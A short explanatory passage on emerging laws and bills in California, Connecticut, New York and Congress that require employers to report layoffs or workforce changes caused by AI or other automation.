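New disclosure rules may improve the data. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) describes a California law that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state must then publish quarterly summaries. Littler notes that existing penalties stay the same. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to address in their WARN notices whether a reduction is connected to AI or other technology,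 according to Giella.

These rules still apply only to layoffs. A New York bill would go further by making private employers report how AI affects their workforce and business practices, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In late August, supporters were still asking the governor to sign it. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, expects the data to cover hiring and retraining as well.
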